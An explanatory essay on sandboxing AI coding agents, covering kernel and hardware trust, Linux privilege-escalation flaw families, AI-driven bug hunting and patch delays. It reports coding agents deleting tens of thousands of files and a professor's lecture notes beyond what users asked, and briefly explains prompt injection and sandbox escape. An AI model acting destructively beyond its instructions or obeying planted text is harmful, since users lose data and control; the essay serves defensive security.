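# Sandboxing untrusted software: why the kernel and the hardware belong in the threat model

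## What a sandbox is and what it relies on

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the software inside it can read, change or reach. Web browsers run each page's code in one, phones run apps in them, and cloud companies use them to separate different customers' programs. The idea is older than the name. By the early 1970s many people shared each large computer, and unless something stopped it, one person's program could read or overwrite everyone else's files. The engineers who worked on that problem introduced most of the vocabulary used today.

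Sandboxes are for untrusted software, meaning code that a machine's owner must assume could act against them, whether a stranger or an AI model wrote it. An escape happens whenever sandboxed software reads, changes or reaches something the sandbox should have denied it.

### Why an agent's code counts as untrusted

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running commands, editing files or using a network. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes how coding agents in 2026 install packages, run tests and use the network on their own, while many developers let them proceed without approving each step. The agent then has all the developer's permissions. Its code is untrusted even though the developer owns the machine and means it no harm, because the developer's intentions don't determine what the agent does.

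The model can make mistakes. In September 2026 Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) traces the error to a Windows directory junction, an entry that looks like a folder but leads somewhere else on the disk. In November the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox kept older versions where Claude could not reach them. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but in both cases an honest user lost files.

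The model can also follow instructions that its user never wrote. A web page, bug report or code comment may contain text addressed to the model, and models do not reliably distinguish it from a genuine request. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If an agent obeys the text, whoever planted it can act through the agent with the developer's permissions.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats the agent as the adversary and assumes it controls everything inside the sandbox, whatever made it hostile. That seems right, because a mistaken request to delete a folder is the same request as a malicious one, and the sandbox has only the request to act on. The chip maker NVIDIA also tells developers to treat AI-generated code as untrusted by default. But in an informal survey by Prasakis, 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents,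 and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts and treats the result as anecdotal.

### The layers of a computer

The program, for instance a script that an agent has just written, is at the top of the stack. Many programs run inside a language runtime, the software that executes code in a language such as Python or JavaScript. Neither the program nor the runtime can open a file, send data or start another program without making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request and, where hardware is involved, passes the work to a device driver, the code that operates a disk, a network card or a graphics chip.

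Many servers also have a hypervisor, a layer that creates virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own kernel) and keeps them apart. Firmware, the code that ships in the machine's chips, starts the hardware and loads the software above it. At the bottom are the processor, which executes every layer's instructions, and the memory, which holds every layer's data. This layered description is simplified, since drivers usually run as part of the kernel, some hypervisors do too, and some firmware keeps running after start-up.

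The processor hardware stops a program from ignoring the kernel. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest form of this mechanism. A special register holds two numbers that mark out the stretch of memory a program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. To prevent a program from loading its own numbers, the processor allows changes to the register only while an extra bit, the privileged state bit, is on. Only the supervisor, as people then called the kernel, runs with the bit on. A program can turn it on only through an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor at an entry point fixed in advance.

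That instruction developed into the modern system call, and the bit's two settings are now called kernel mode and user mode. The two modes are sharply separated from each other, but programs running in kernel mode are not separated in the same way. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that on Windows each application gets a private range of addresses, while all kernel-mode code shares a single one. A driver that writes to the wrong address by mistake can therefore damage the operating system or another driver.

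Page tables have since replaced the pair of numbers. A program uses its own private virtual addresses, and the page tables map them to physical addresses in the memory chips, one page (a block of memory, often 4 kilobytes) at a time. Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* describes how the processor's memory management unit handles each access. The unit looks up the address, following up to five levels of tables if it has no recent copy of the answer. Each page has permission bits. If they forbid the access, or the tables have no entry for the page, the unit raises a page fault, which interrupts the program and starts a routine in the kernel. If the access was forbidden, the kernel usually ends the program.

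The kernel writes these tables and keeps them in the same memory chips as everything else. The tables must therefore also block ordinary programs from reaching the pages that hold them. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed this circularity in their simpler machine and called it a "common strategy and sometime cause of confusion".

### One forbidden read, layer by layer

Suppose an agent writes a test script that tries to read the file where the operating system stores users' hashed passwords. Only the administrator may read that file, and the script runs as an ordinary user. A well-equipped machine can block the attempt at almost every layer.

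| Layer | What blocks the read | What the block takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The agent's file tool rejects any path outside the project folder | The request goes through the tool, which a running script has no need to do |
| Language runtime | A runtime with permission settings declines to open the file | The runtime has no flaw, and the script cannot start a program outside it |
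| System call | A rule attached to the script rejects every request to open files outside the project | The kernel applies the rule to every relevant call |
| Kernel | The permission check compares the file's access rights with the identity of the script and returns an error | The check is correct, and so is the kernel's record of that identity |
| Driver | The disk driver serves the kernel's file system, so the script cannot fetch the raw contents of the disk | No flaw in any driver gives a program access to kernel memory |
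| Hypervisor, if the script runs in a virtual machine | The host's password file lies outside the virtual machine, and a second set of page tables excludes the host's memory | The hypervisor, its simulated devices and its tables are sound |
| Firmware | A signature check at start-up rejects an altered kernel that lacks the permission check | The firmware and its keys are genuine |
| Processor | If a copy of the file is in kernel memory, the memory management unit faults when the script tries to read it | The tables are correct, and the chip reveals nothing in the course of refusing |
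| Memory | Nothing | Each cell still holds the value that the processor last wrote there |

The entries in the right-hand column point to lower layers of the system. In the fourth row's example, a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could change the record of the script's identity so that the script counts as the administrator. The permission check would then run as its programmers intended and grant the read. This is a privilege escalation, meaning that the script has gained rights the system should have withheld. The file tool and the runtime would still have the correct rules, but software that controls the kernel can bypass both.

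If a memory cell that holds part of a page table changes value, the memory management unit uses the corrupted entry, and no other component can catch the error.

Each layer depends mostly on the layers beneath it. If the language runtime has a flaw, the kernel still checks the script's request and returns an error. A flaw in a virtual machine's kernel exposes that machine's password file, but the hypervisor still protects the host's. The damage a flaw can do depends on how deep it is and on what the layers beneath it still enforce.

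### What enforcement depends on

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, gave enforcement its standard description. A reference monitor checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what its user may do. To count as secure, the mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
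2. It runs on every reference, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, as a reference monitor would. But programs had to go through the supervisor to read from or write to any device, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the hardware did not meet the second requirement. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor, the third requirement fails, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis. The same dilemma applies to current general-purpose kernels, which run to millions of lines.

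In its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the US Department of Defense (1985) used the term "trusted computing base" so that it could also cover systems too large to meet the third requirement. The term refers to all the hardware, firmware and software critical to protection, with the boundary drawn so that nobody has to trust anything outside it. The current definition from the US standards institute, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, also covers hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" here means that the rule depends on a component, whether or not that dependence is justified. The Department of Defense added that in a general-purpose system the base may include the entire operating system, and that the more code the base contains, the harder it is to be confident in it.

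*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) reaches the same conclusion by considering a customer who gives private data to a borrowed program, which needs the data to do its job. Lampson called the problem of keeping the program from passing that data to the program's owner the confinement problem, and anyone who lets an agent work on private files now has it. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would solve it, but Lampson thought this quite impractical because it forbids even calls to the supervisor. Under a weaker rule, whatever a confined program calls must itself be confined unless the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it.

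A supervisor that confines a program must block more than files and messages. In one of Lampson's examples, a program leaks data by varying how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program recovers the data by watching the computer slow down and speed up. Lampson called such paths covert channels. He argued that a supervisor could find and block each one, but conceded that there is unlikely to be any rigorous way of identifying them all.

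### Attack surface and threat model

The attack surface consists of the parts of a system to which untrusted software can send input. It is a separate list from the trusted computing base, which covers what must work. Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting opportunities for attack instead of known bugs, because a count of known bugs misses the undiscovered one that an attacker may use. In their account, the surface grows with more targets, more channels leading to them, and more permissive access rights. They used the measure only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of Windows, under the same assumptions.

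A component can be part of the trusted computing base but barely part of the attack surface. Nearly every protection on a machine relies on the start-up firmware, for example, yet an ordinary script may have almost no way to send it input. The kernel's system calls are part of both, so they are the obvious place to look for vulnerabilities.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because "no one knows how to build a system without flaws". Several of them shorten one list or the other. Economy of mechanism keeps the enforcing part small. Least privilege gives each program only the rights its job requires, and fail-safe defaults deny anything not expressly allowed. Complete mediation is the same as Anderson's second requirement. Least common mechanism means minimising whatever all users share and depend on, since every shared part is a possible path between them. A kernel that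 serves both an agent and its owner is one such shared part. The remaining three principles are open design, separation of privilege (two keys instead of one) and controls that people find easy to use correctly.

Deciding how much protection is enough requires a threat model, which states what must be protected, from whom, what those attackers can do, and what is assumed. Anderson held that designers should decide which threats a system must withstand before they design it. The designers of the systems Anderson examined had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so their controls contained accidents but failed against deliberate attacks. Anderson's own model assumed a hostile user who could write and run programs. It also assumed hardware that worked properly or tolerated its own faults, and Anderson judged that hardware failure "generally has little security impact except for a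 few isolated incidents". That judgment was based on experience up to 1972. Whether it still holds for today's chips is an empirical question, and anyone who leaves the hardware out of a threat model is assuming that it does without checking.

### The claim and how to test it

The argument so far comes down to one sentence: a protection holds only if everything in its trusted computing base holds.

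Read strictly, this claim is true by definition, because the base is whatever the protection depends on. It becomes testable for a particular sandbox once someone lists the components that a given rule depends on. The prediction is that if untrusted software can trigger a serious fault in any listed component, it can do something the rule forbids, even if every setting in the layers above is correct. A serious fault is one in the work that the rule relies on, so a kernel bug that misprints the date does not count.

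If a component on the list can fail in this way while the rule survives, it does not belong on the list for that rule. For example, if the owner encrypts a file and keeps the key on another machine, software that takes over the kernel still cannot read the contents. The kernel is therefore not in the base for the file's secrecy, but it is in the base for the file's survival, because whoever controls the kernel can delete the file.

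A sound kernel and sound hardware are also not enough, because a sandbox can't correct a rule that grants too much access. In the two Claude cases, nothing suggests that a kernel or a chip failed. The agent deleted files that it had permission to delete.

### Three kinds of harm

The encrypted file shows why it is useful to specify which harm a protection is meant to prevent. Saltzer and Schroeder, following earlier specialists, sort violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. For a sandbox, these correspond to reading secrets, changing data or gaining control, and stopping the service.

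The first harm is that the script reads the password file. The second is that it alters the file, perhaps to give itself an administrator's password. Gaining control also counts as modification, because the kernel bases its decisions on stored data, such as user identities and page tables, and software that can change the right data can change those decisions. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an intruder can alter information without being able to see it. The script can do the third harm without reading or altering the file, by crashing the machine or using up its memory so that nobody can log in.

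A fault need not cause all three. A flaw that only leaks data doesn't alter files or stop the machine, and may leave no trace. Lampson similarly noted that a customer has the wrong output as evidence when a borrowed program does its job badly, but generally gets no sign when it leaks data.

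## How kernel bugs defeat the protections above them

One kernel bug can defeat several protections at once because the kernel enforces all of them. Suppose the script from the password-file example now runs in a container, a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system but shares the host's kernel. Three things protect the host's password file from the script. File permissions let only the administrator open the file. The container boundary hides it, because the kernel shows the script a different set of files. A system-call filter, a list of requests the kernel refuses from a given process, blocks calls the script doesn't need.

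The user's identity, the container's view of the system and the system call filter all depend on data in kernel memory and on kernel code that checks it. The kernel keeps a record for every process, which contains or points to the data for all three. Software that can write to kernel memory can therefore change all of them. Software that runs in kernel mode doesn't need system calls, so the filter doesn't restrict it.

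On Linux the administrator account is called root. Root inside a container is not automatically root on the host, because the kernel can withhold rights from it, but a kernel flaw can undo that restriction too.

A filter can still keep the script from triggering the flaw by refusing the system call that leads to the faulty code. This shrinks the attack surface but leaves the kernel in the trusted computing base.

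Most of the flaws below are local privilege escalations, which an attacker can exploit only if they can already run code on the machine with limited rights. Someone attacking a web server from outside must first find a way to do that, but an agent in a sandbox already can, because its work involves running code.

### Four kinds of flaw

Most of the Linux kernel is written in C, and managing memory by hand in C leads directly to two common kinds of flaw.

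A use after free occurs when the kernel frees a block of memory and allocates it to another task while older code still has the block's address. The older code then reads or changes data that no longer belongs to it. If an attacker can influence what is now in the block, the kernel may treat the attacker's data as its own. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes finding such a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server with OpenAI's o3 model and no additional tools. The general defence is to harden the allocator, the part of the kernel that assigns memory. A hardened allocator delays the reuse of freed blocks or keeps different kinds of data apart, which makes it less likely that an attacker can exploit a stale address.

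An out-of-bounds write happens when code writes past the end of its block of memory and overwrites whatever comes next. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes one in the kernel's network file server. A programmer had set aside 112 bytes for storing replies, enough for the longest reply at the time, and noted that support for other operations would come soon. One of the later replies could exceed 112 bytes. Nobody noticed until Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, searched the kernel with Claude Code.

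Memory-safe languages such as Rust address both kinds. The Rust compiler rejects most code that could use freed memory, and a running Rust program stops when it is about to write out of bounds. Kernel developers now accept Rust, but they can't quickly rewrite the tens of millions of lines of existing code. LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* reports that the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman also credits fitting Rust in with cleaning up the C code around it, an improvement that would remain even if Rust disappeared.

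Address randomisation makes the remaining memory errors harder to exploit. The kernel loads at a different address each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know where the valuable data is. But a second flaw that leaks an address can defeat this protection until the next restart.

A race condition is a timing bug. The kernel checks that an action is allowed, but something changes before the kernel carries it out, so the check is no longer valid. The usual remedy is a lock that prevents such changes until the action is complete. Rust prevents some races, but not those in which each step is legal and only the order is wrong.

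When a permission check is missing, kernel code performs a privileged action without checking whether the caller may request it. This violates Anderson's second requirement, that the monitor run on every reference. The bug doesn't corrupt memory, so hardened allocators, randomisation and memory-safe languages don't prevent it. Switching off unused features helps against this and the other three kinds of bug, because untrusted software can't trigger a flaw in code that the kernel never loads.

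### The page-cache family

Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps recently used files in memory, in the page cache. Every process that reads a file gets the same cached copy. Containers started from the same image (a packaged set of files) usually share the underlying files on the host, so they also share the cached copies. This is safe as long as a process with read-only permission can't change them.

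Several Linux flaws have broken that condition by letting a process with read access change the cached copy. Every other process that read the file then got the altered version, including processes in other containers that shared it. If the file was a program that runs as root, the altered program ran as root, even though all the file permissions were still set correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism addresses this danger by warning designers against sharing more than they must.

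Dirty COW was a race condition in copy-on-write, the technique by which the kernel makes a private copy of a shared page before a process modifies its own view of it. The race could send the change to the shared page instead. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2007, and attackers were already using it when maintainers published the fix in October 2016. Dirty Pipe, which Max Kellermann disclosed in March 2022, did not depend on a race. The kernel failed to clear an old marker when it reused a buffer, and kernels released since 2020 were vulnerable. vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* places Dirty Pipe in the same family as the flaws of 2026.

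Copy Fail, made public on 29 April 2026, was a logic error in a module that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption functions. UCLA (2026) traces it to an optimisation from 2017. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026), a government alert, rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and lists as affected every major Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu) with a kernel released since 2017. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says many Linux-based containers are also affected. CERT/CC dates the module from kernel version 4.17, but UCLA counts versions from 4.14 as vulnerable, so an administrator running 4.14, 4.15 or 4.16 is safer treating it as vulnerable.

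The sequence of events was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The Linux security team receives the report |
| 1 April | Maintainers add the fix to the main kernel |
| 22 April | The flaw gets its CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities |
| 29 April | Public disclosure |
| By 30 April | A working exploit is public, and the first reports of attacks appear |

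Orca Security, a cloud security company, points out that the file on disk does not change, so a tool that checks files for tampering may find nothing wrong. For machines that could not be updated immediately, Orca recommended disabling the module or using a system-call filter to block AF_ALG, the interface that leads to it. Few programs need AF_ALG, so blocking it has little effect on most systems.

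Theori found Copy Fail with Xint, its AI-based testing platform. CyberScoop criticized how Theori announced the flaw, on a dedicated website whose AI-generated text was alarming but gave little technical detail. Administrators had to judge the flaw's urgency from that text on a day when attackers were about to get working code.

More flaws in the same family followed. Hyunwoo Kim disclosed the closely related Dirty Frag before a fix existed. Fragnesia came next and again affected kernels from version 4.14 onward. LinuxTeck reports that the fixes for Fragnesia are now in the main kernel and the stable releases that distributions build on. Another variant, DirtyClone, was fixed on 21 May. These flaws have different causes, so a patch for one did not protect against the next. According to the newsletter *The Shrinking Security Margin*, maintainers eventually moved to retire AF_ALG instead of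 continuing to repair it.

An attack on a vulnerable kernel can still fail. An engineer at Red Hat tested Fragnesia on OpenShift, the company's platform for running containers, with a kernel that was known to be vulnerable and included the faulty component. In an ordinary container with the platform's default restrictions, the exploit failed almost at once. The test covered only one exploit on one configuration, and another exploit for the same flaw might avoid whatever stopped this one. Still, the result is evidence that restrictions above the kernel can keep software from reaching a flaw, even though they can't contain software that has already exploited it. Virtual machines add a different kind of separation, since each guest has its own kernel and page cache.

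### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Copy Fail had been in the kernel for nine years when Theori found it, and AI models have since turned up older bugs. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model found flaws between 10 and 27 years old, the oldest in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. For a while, the need to check each finding delayed reports. Carlini had several hundred more suspected Linux bugs but would not report them without validating each one, because unchecked reports would waste the maintainers' time.

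In October 2026 OpenAI automated most of that checking. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a pipeline of AI agents that looks for kernel flaws, proves that they are real, tests whether they give root, and drafts patches. The model was one that OpenAI had not yet released, GPT-6 Cyber. Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, gives the figures for each stage:

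| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents choose which code to examine | 5,034 areas with 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel |
| Agents read that code | 2,308 suspected flaws in 12 hours |
| Agents try to reproduce each flaw in a virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Agents try to turn the reproduced flaws into attacks | 1,169 working root exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaked information |
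| Removal of duplicates | 948 distinct flaws that give root |

In the third stage, the agents wrote a test program for each suspected flaw and ran it in a virtual machine with tools that detect memory errors, which makes these results much stronger than a list of suspicions. The tests did not confirm about a quarter of the suspected flaws, in some cases because time ran out or the right conditions were missing, so a few of those may also be real.

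In one early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks were miscounted because they had reached root through a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. OpenAI tightened the procedure after discovering this. Such mistakes inflate the number of distinct flaws, but they don't suggest the tested system was any safer, because the attacks still reached root.

The agents chose the 7% of the kernel that looked most promising. The remaining code probably has fewer exploitable flaws per line, so multiplying 948 by fourteen would probably overestimate the total. Much of that code is drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have. Antipov also stresses that the exploits need local access and that OpenAI tested particular configurations, so the result doesn't mean that anyone can break into any Linux server over the internet.

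#### What the maintainers have done with it

People reviewed the causes, the exploits and the proposed patches before anything went to the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes the company's wider programme for repairing open-source software, shows why this review is needed. Even the best models produce many false positives and the maintainers already have a backlog, so engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every finding in that programme by hand.

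OpenAI sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious. By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were discussing 299 in public, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). Linux developers did some of this work independently. If all 61 are among the 948 root flaws, about 6% of those had a merged fix by then. The number will have grown since, but the machines found flaws far faster than people could review and merge the fixes.

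#### What the costs suggest about defences

The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. That covers finding and reproducing the flaw, building the exploit and drafting the patch, but not the cost of the people who built the pipeline or reviewed its output. By comparison, hacking competitions have paid roughly $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this type. Many easy flaws can bring the average down while some remain expensive.

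The targets had their usual protections switched on. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) lists address randomisation, two processor features that stop the kernel from running or reading a program's memory when it shouldn't, and a check on data copied between programs and the kernel. These protections make bugs more laborious to exploit but don't remove them. For years that was a good defence, because only a few skilled people could do the work and their time was expensive. At $1,280 per flaw, labour is a much weaker deterrent. The 291 information leaks also matter because address randomisation depends on keeping addresses secret.

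OpenAI's agents also attacked the environment that Google uses for kernelCTF, a competition in exploiting the Linux kernel. This environment is hardened and has a smaller attack surface. OpenNET reports that 21 root exploits and 25 information leaks worked there. The count fell from 948 to 21, but nobody can calculate what share of exploits the hardening stopped without knowing how many the agents tried. 21 is still a large number for the competition, since human entrants had demonstrated 26 root exploits there in all of 2026.

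My reading of these figures would be too confident if it ranked individual defences.

Removing kernel code from an attacker's reach remains useful even as exploits take less effort to develop, unlike defences that only make exploitation harder. This means unloading unused modules, refusing system calls the sandbox doesn't need, and deleting old code from the kernel.

### The patch gap

A published fix protects nobody until someone installs it. The patch gap is the time between the two, and every machine has its own.

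Linux developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it appears and see which code was wrong. Copy Fail's fix was in the main kernel for 28 days before the announcement. For DirtyClone, the security company JFrog published a working exploit on 25 June, 35 days after the fix, and *The Shrinking Security Margin* reports that many distributions had still not shipped the fix by then. These intervals don't directly measure how long users took to install the fixes, but users of those distributions had to wait more than five weeks.

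Several steps cause the delay. Maintainers copy the fix from the main kernel into older stable versions, each distribution tests and packages it, and an administrator installs the package. Even then, the machine normally runs the old kernel until it restarts, unless it has a live-patching system that can replace parts of the running kernel. Rebuilding a container with the latest software doesn't update the kernel, because the container uses the host's kernel.

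Attackers have become faster. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, gives the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2026. The 2026 figure means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the starting point of the count. The average can include only flaws that someone exploited, so it doesn't describe the typical kernel bug, which nobody ever attacks. But for the flaws that matter most, a monthly update schedule now starts too late.

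This speed weakens the two customs developers have used to protect people during the gap. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developers privately and everyone keeps quiet until a fix is ready. The kernel's tradition is to fix security bugs openly but without drawing attention to them. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, Jeff Kaufman argued in May 2026 that the first custom depends on few other people finding the same flaw during the quiet period, and the second on few people noticing what a fix reveals. AI models make both conditions less likely to hold.

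There is some evidence of the first effect. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, argues that developers should treat bugs found by AI as already public. If several people with similar models find the same bug within weeks, a long period of secrecy mostly keeps the information from defenders.

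### Who gains from mass bug-finding

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* argues that defenders have a head start but must use it. The claim of a head start has a sound basis. A developer can search code before releasing it, and one merged fix eventually protects everyone who updates. An attacker who finds a flaw benefits only until someone else finds and repairs it. The duplicates are encouraging in this respect, because if different searchers tend to find the same bugs, defenders' fixes remove many of the bugs that attackers would have found.

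Mass searching for bugs also encourages maintainers to discard code, which they then no longer have to patch. TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent kernel releases, and that the count of catalogued vulnerabilities could pass 2,000 with Linux 7.3. It says one benefit of the many bug reports is that maintainers have removed a batch of old drivers and the entire subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line.

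Most of the catalogued bugs are also minor. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026), an AI-assisted review of 481 entries, concluded that generally none justified an emergency patch. A few were urgent for particular deployments, including one that let an untrusted virtual machine take over its host on certain AMD systems. According to SecurityWeek, the US government's list of vulnerabilities with known attacks includes just over two dozen in the Linux kernel, including one connected with a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The list omits undetected attacks, so it understates the danger, but it suggests that attackers use a small fraction of the existing bugs.

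These reassuring numbers apply better to an ordinary server than to an agent's sandbox. A flaw that requires local access is a low priority on a machine where only trusted people run programs, but it may be all an attacker needs to escape the sandbox on a machine that runs untrusted code all day.

Attackers may have the advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to close all of them on every machine. The supply of flaws also doesn't appear to be running out so far. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against the kernel and found 166 distinct root flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. After three months of fixes, the newer model found 948 at well under half the price per flaw. The second run had a larger budget as well as a better model, so the comparison can't show how many flaws remain. It does show that a kernel may still contain many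 flaws that a later model can find after an earlier one has searched it.

Mass bug-finding probably favours defenders in the long run, because fixes accumulate and deleted code stays deleted. During the transition, the advantage depends largely on how fast each operator updates. An operator who installs kernel fixes within days loses little from their publication and gains from every flaw removed. But one who updates every few months runs a kernel with publicly documented flaws, and turning those into attacks now takes little effort.

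An operator can also reduce exposure before a fix exists. In April 2026, a sandbox whose filter already blocked access to AF_ALG kept its software from reaching the Copy Fail flaw, even if the host was unpatched.

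## Device drivers, graphics processors and direct memory access

A device driver turns the kernel's general requests into commands for a particular device. When a program reads a file, the file system works out which blocks of the disk hold it. The disk driver then writes the matching commands into the disk controller's registers, waits for a signal that the controller has finished, and passes the data back. Every model of network card or graphics chip has its own registers and commands, so a general-purpose kernel needs thousands of drivers.

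Most Linux drivers run in kernel mode, partly for speed. Switching between kernel mode and user mode takes time, and a user-mode driver for a fast network card would have to switch very often. Drivers are also easier to write when they can call the kernel's own functions and share its data. However, a faulty kernel-mode driver can overwrite any part of the kernel.

Linux presents many devices to programs as files. A program opens the device file and sends control requests through a single system call, ioctl. The call carries a request number, whose meaning depends on the driver, and usually the address of a block of parameters. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for adding support for graphics processors (GPUs) to Google's sandbox gVisor, shows why a general system-call filter is poorly suited to controlling these requests. The filter can compare the request number with a list,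 but it cannot follow the address and read the parameters. One of NVIDIA's request numbers covers many commands, and the parameters determine which one the driver runs, so a filter that allows that number allows all of those commands.

The driver maps memory into the program's address space, and the program reads and writes most of its data there directly instead of sending it in control requests.

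### How faulty drivers are

The best-known evidence that drivers are especially error-prone comes from *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, published in 2001. Chou, Yang and colleagues ran twelve automatic checkers over 21 snapshots of Linux spanning seven years. Each checker looked for violations of one rule, such as not using freed memory, and together they found about 1,000 bugs. Drivers made up about 70% of the code in the last snapshot, so they would have contained most of the bugs even if they had been written as carefully as the rest of the kernel. Chou and colleagues therefore divided the number of errors of each kind by the number of places where a programmer could have made that error. For four of the checkers, the resulting rate in drivers was almost three times the rate in the rest of the kernel. For locking errors, it was almost seven times.

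There are two possible reasons why drivers are prone to bugs. The people who write them often know the device better than the kernel, and few sites own any given device, so fewer people test its driver.

That result is out of date. In *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014), Palix, Thomas and colleagues rebuilt most of the checkers with open-source tools because the originals were not available. After confirming that their versions gave similar results on the old kernel, they ran them on every release from 2.6.0 in 2003 to 3.0 in 2011. They checked the reports by hand and found 3,146 real faults. The code had grown by 160%, but the number of faults present had risen by only 12.5%. Drivers still contained the most faults, but from version 2.6.19 onward their fault rate was about average, and the code specific to each type of processor usually had a higher rate. An earlier version of the study, *Faults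 in Linux*, reported in 2011 that the fault rate of drivers had fallen below that of some other parts of the kernel.

Palix and colleagues think the 2001 study helped bring this about by directing attention to drivers. If so, people who still quote its factor of seven are describing a problem that the study helped to fix. A better reason to worry about drivers is that they make up more than half of the kernel's source code, although no machine loads all of them. In the last kernel that Chou and colleagues examined, the default build for ordinary PCs compiled only about 72,000 of 1.25 million lines of driver code, or 6%. An operator therefore needs to know which drivers a particular machine loads, and which of those the sandboxed software can reach.

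Both studies counted programming faults, many of which an attacker could never use. The newest figures count vulnerabilities, but only for one manufacturer. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 114 vulnerabilities on 30 September 2026. Of these, 98 were in the display driver for Windows and Linux, including its kernel-mode code and firmware, and NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 as high severity. They include out-of-bounds writes, uses after free and faulty access checks, which are also found elsewhere in the kernel. The bulletin lists only what NVIDIA chose to publish and gives no measure of code size, so readers cannot use it to calculate an error rate or compare drivers with the rest of the kernel.

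Another flaw followed on 7 December. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) reports that the Linux driver checked permissions incorrectly, so a program without administrator rights could change memory that it shared with the host and should only have been able to read. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it in driver versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04. The program needed access to the GPU's device files, which a sandbox with a GPU has to grant.

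Attackers seem to be using such flaws. On 6 December NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed that an intruder had got in through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a container, that malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, and that some customers' virtual servers contacted outside addresses. NHN Cloud has not named the driver version or the flaw, so it isn't clear whether the intruder reached the hypervisors through the same flaw or some other weakness.

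### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices transfer data to and from memory themselves, because copying every byte would leave the processor little time for anything else. The driver sets aside a buffer in memory and gives the device the buffer's address and length. The device then reads or writes the buffer and interrupts the processor when it has finished.

The memory management unit, which enforces the page tables, checks only the processor's memory accesses, and a device's transfers don't pass through it. If a driver supplies the wrong address, or the device's firmware is faulty or hostile, the device can overwrite the kernel.

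Many machines therefore have a second unit, the IOMMU, between the devices and main memory. It looks up each address a device uses in a separate set of tables, which the kernel or hypervisor writes, and blocks any transfer the tables don't permit. This limits the damage a broken device can do. It also makes it reasonable to hand a device to a virtual machine, since the hypervisor can restrict the device to that machine's memory.

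Some machines ship with the IOMMU disabled in the firmware settings, and some administrators let devices bypass it because the extra lookups slow down fast hardware. Even when the IOMMU is in use, its tables usually grant access to whole pages, so a device given a small buffer can also reach any unrelated kernel data on the same page. Devices behind the same bridge can sometimes write to each other without going through the IOMMU, in which case the kernel has to treat them as one unit.

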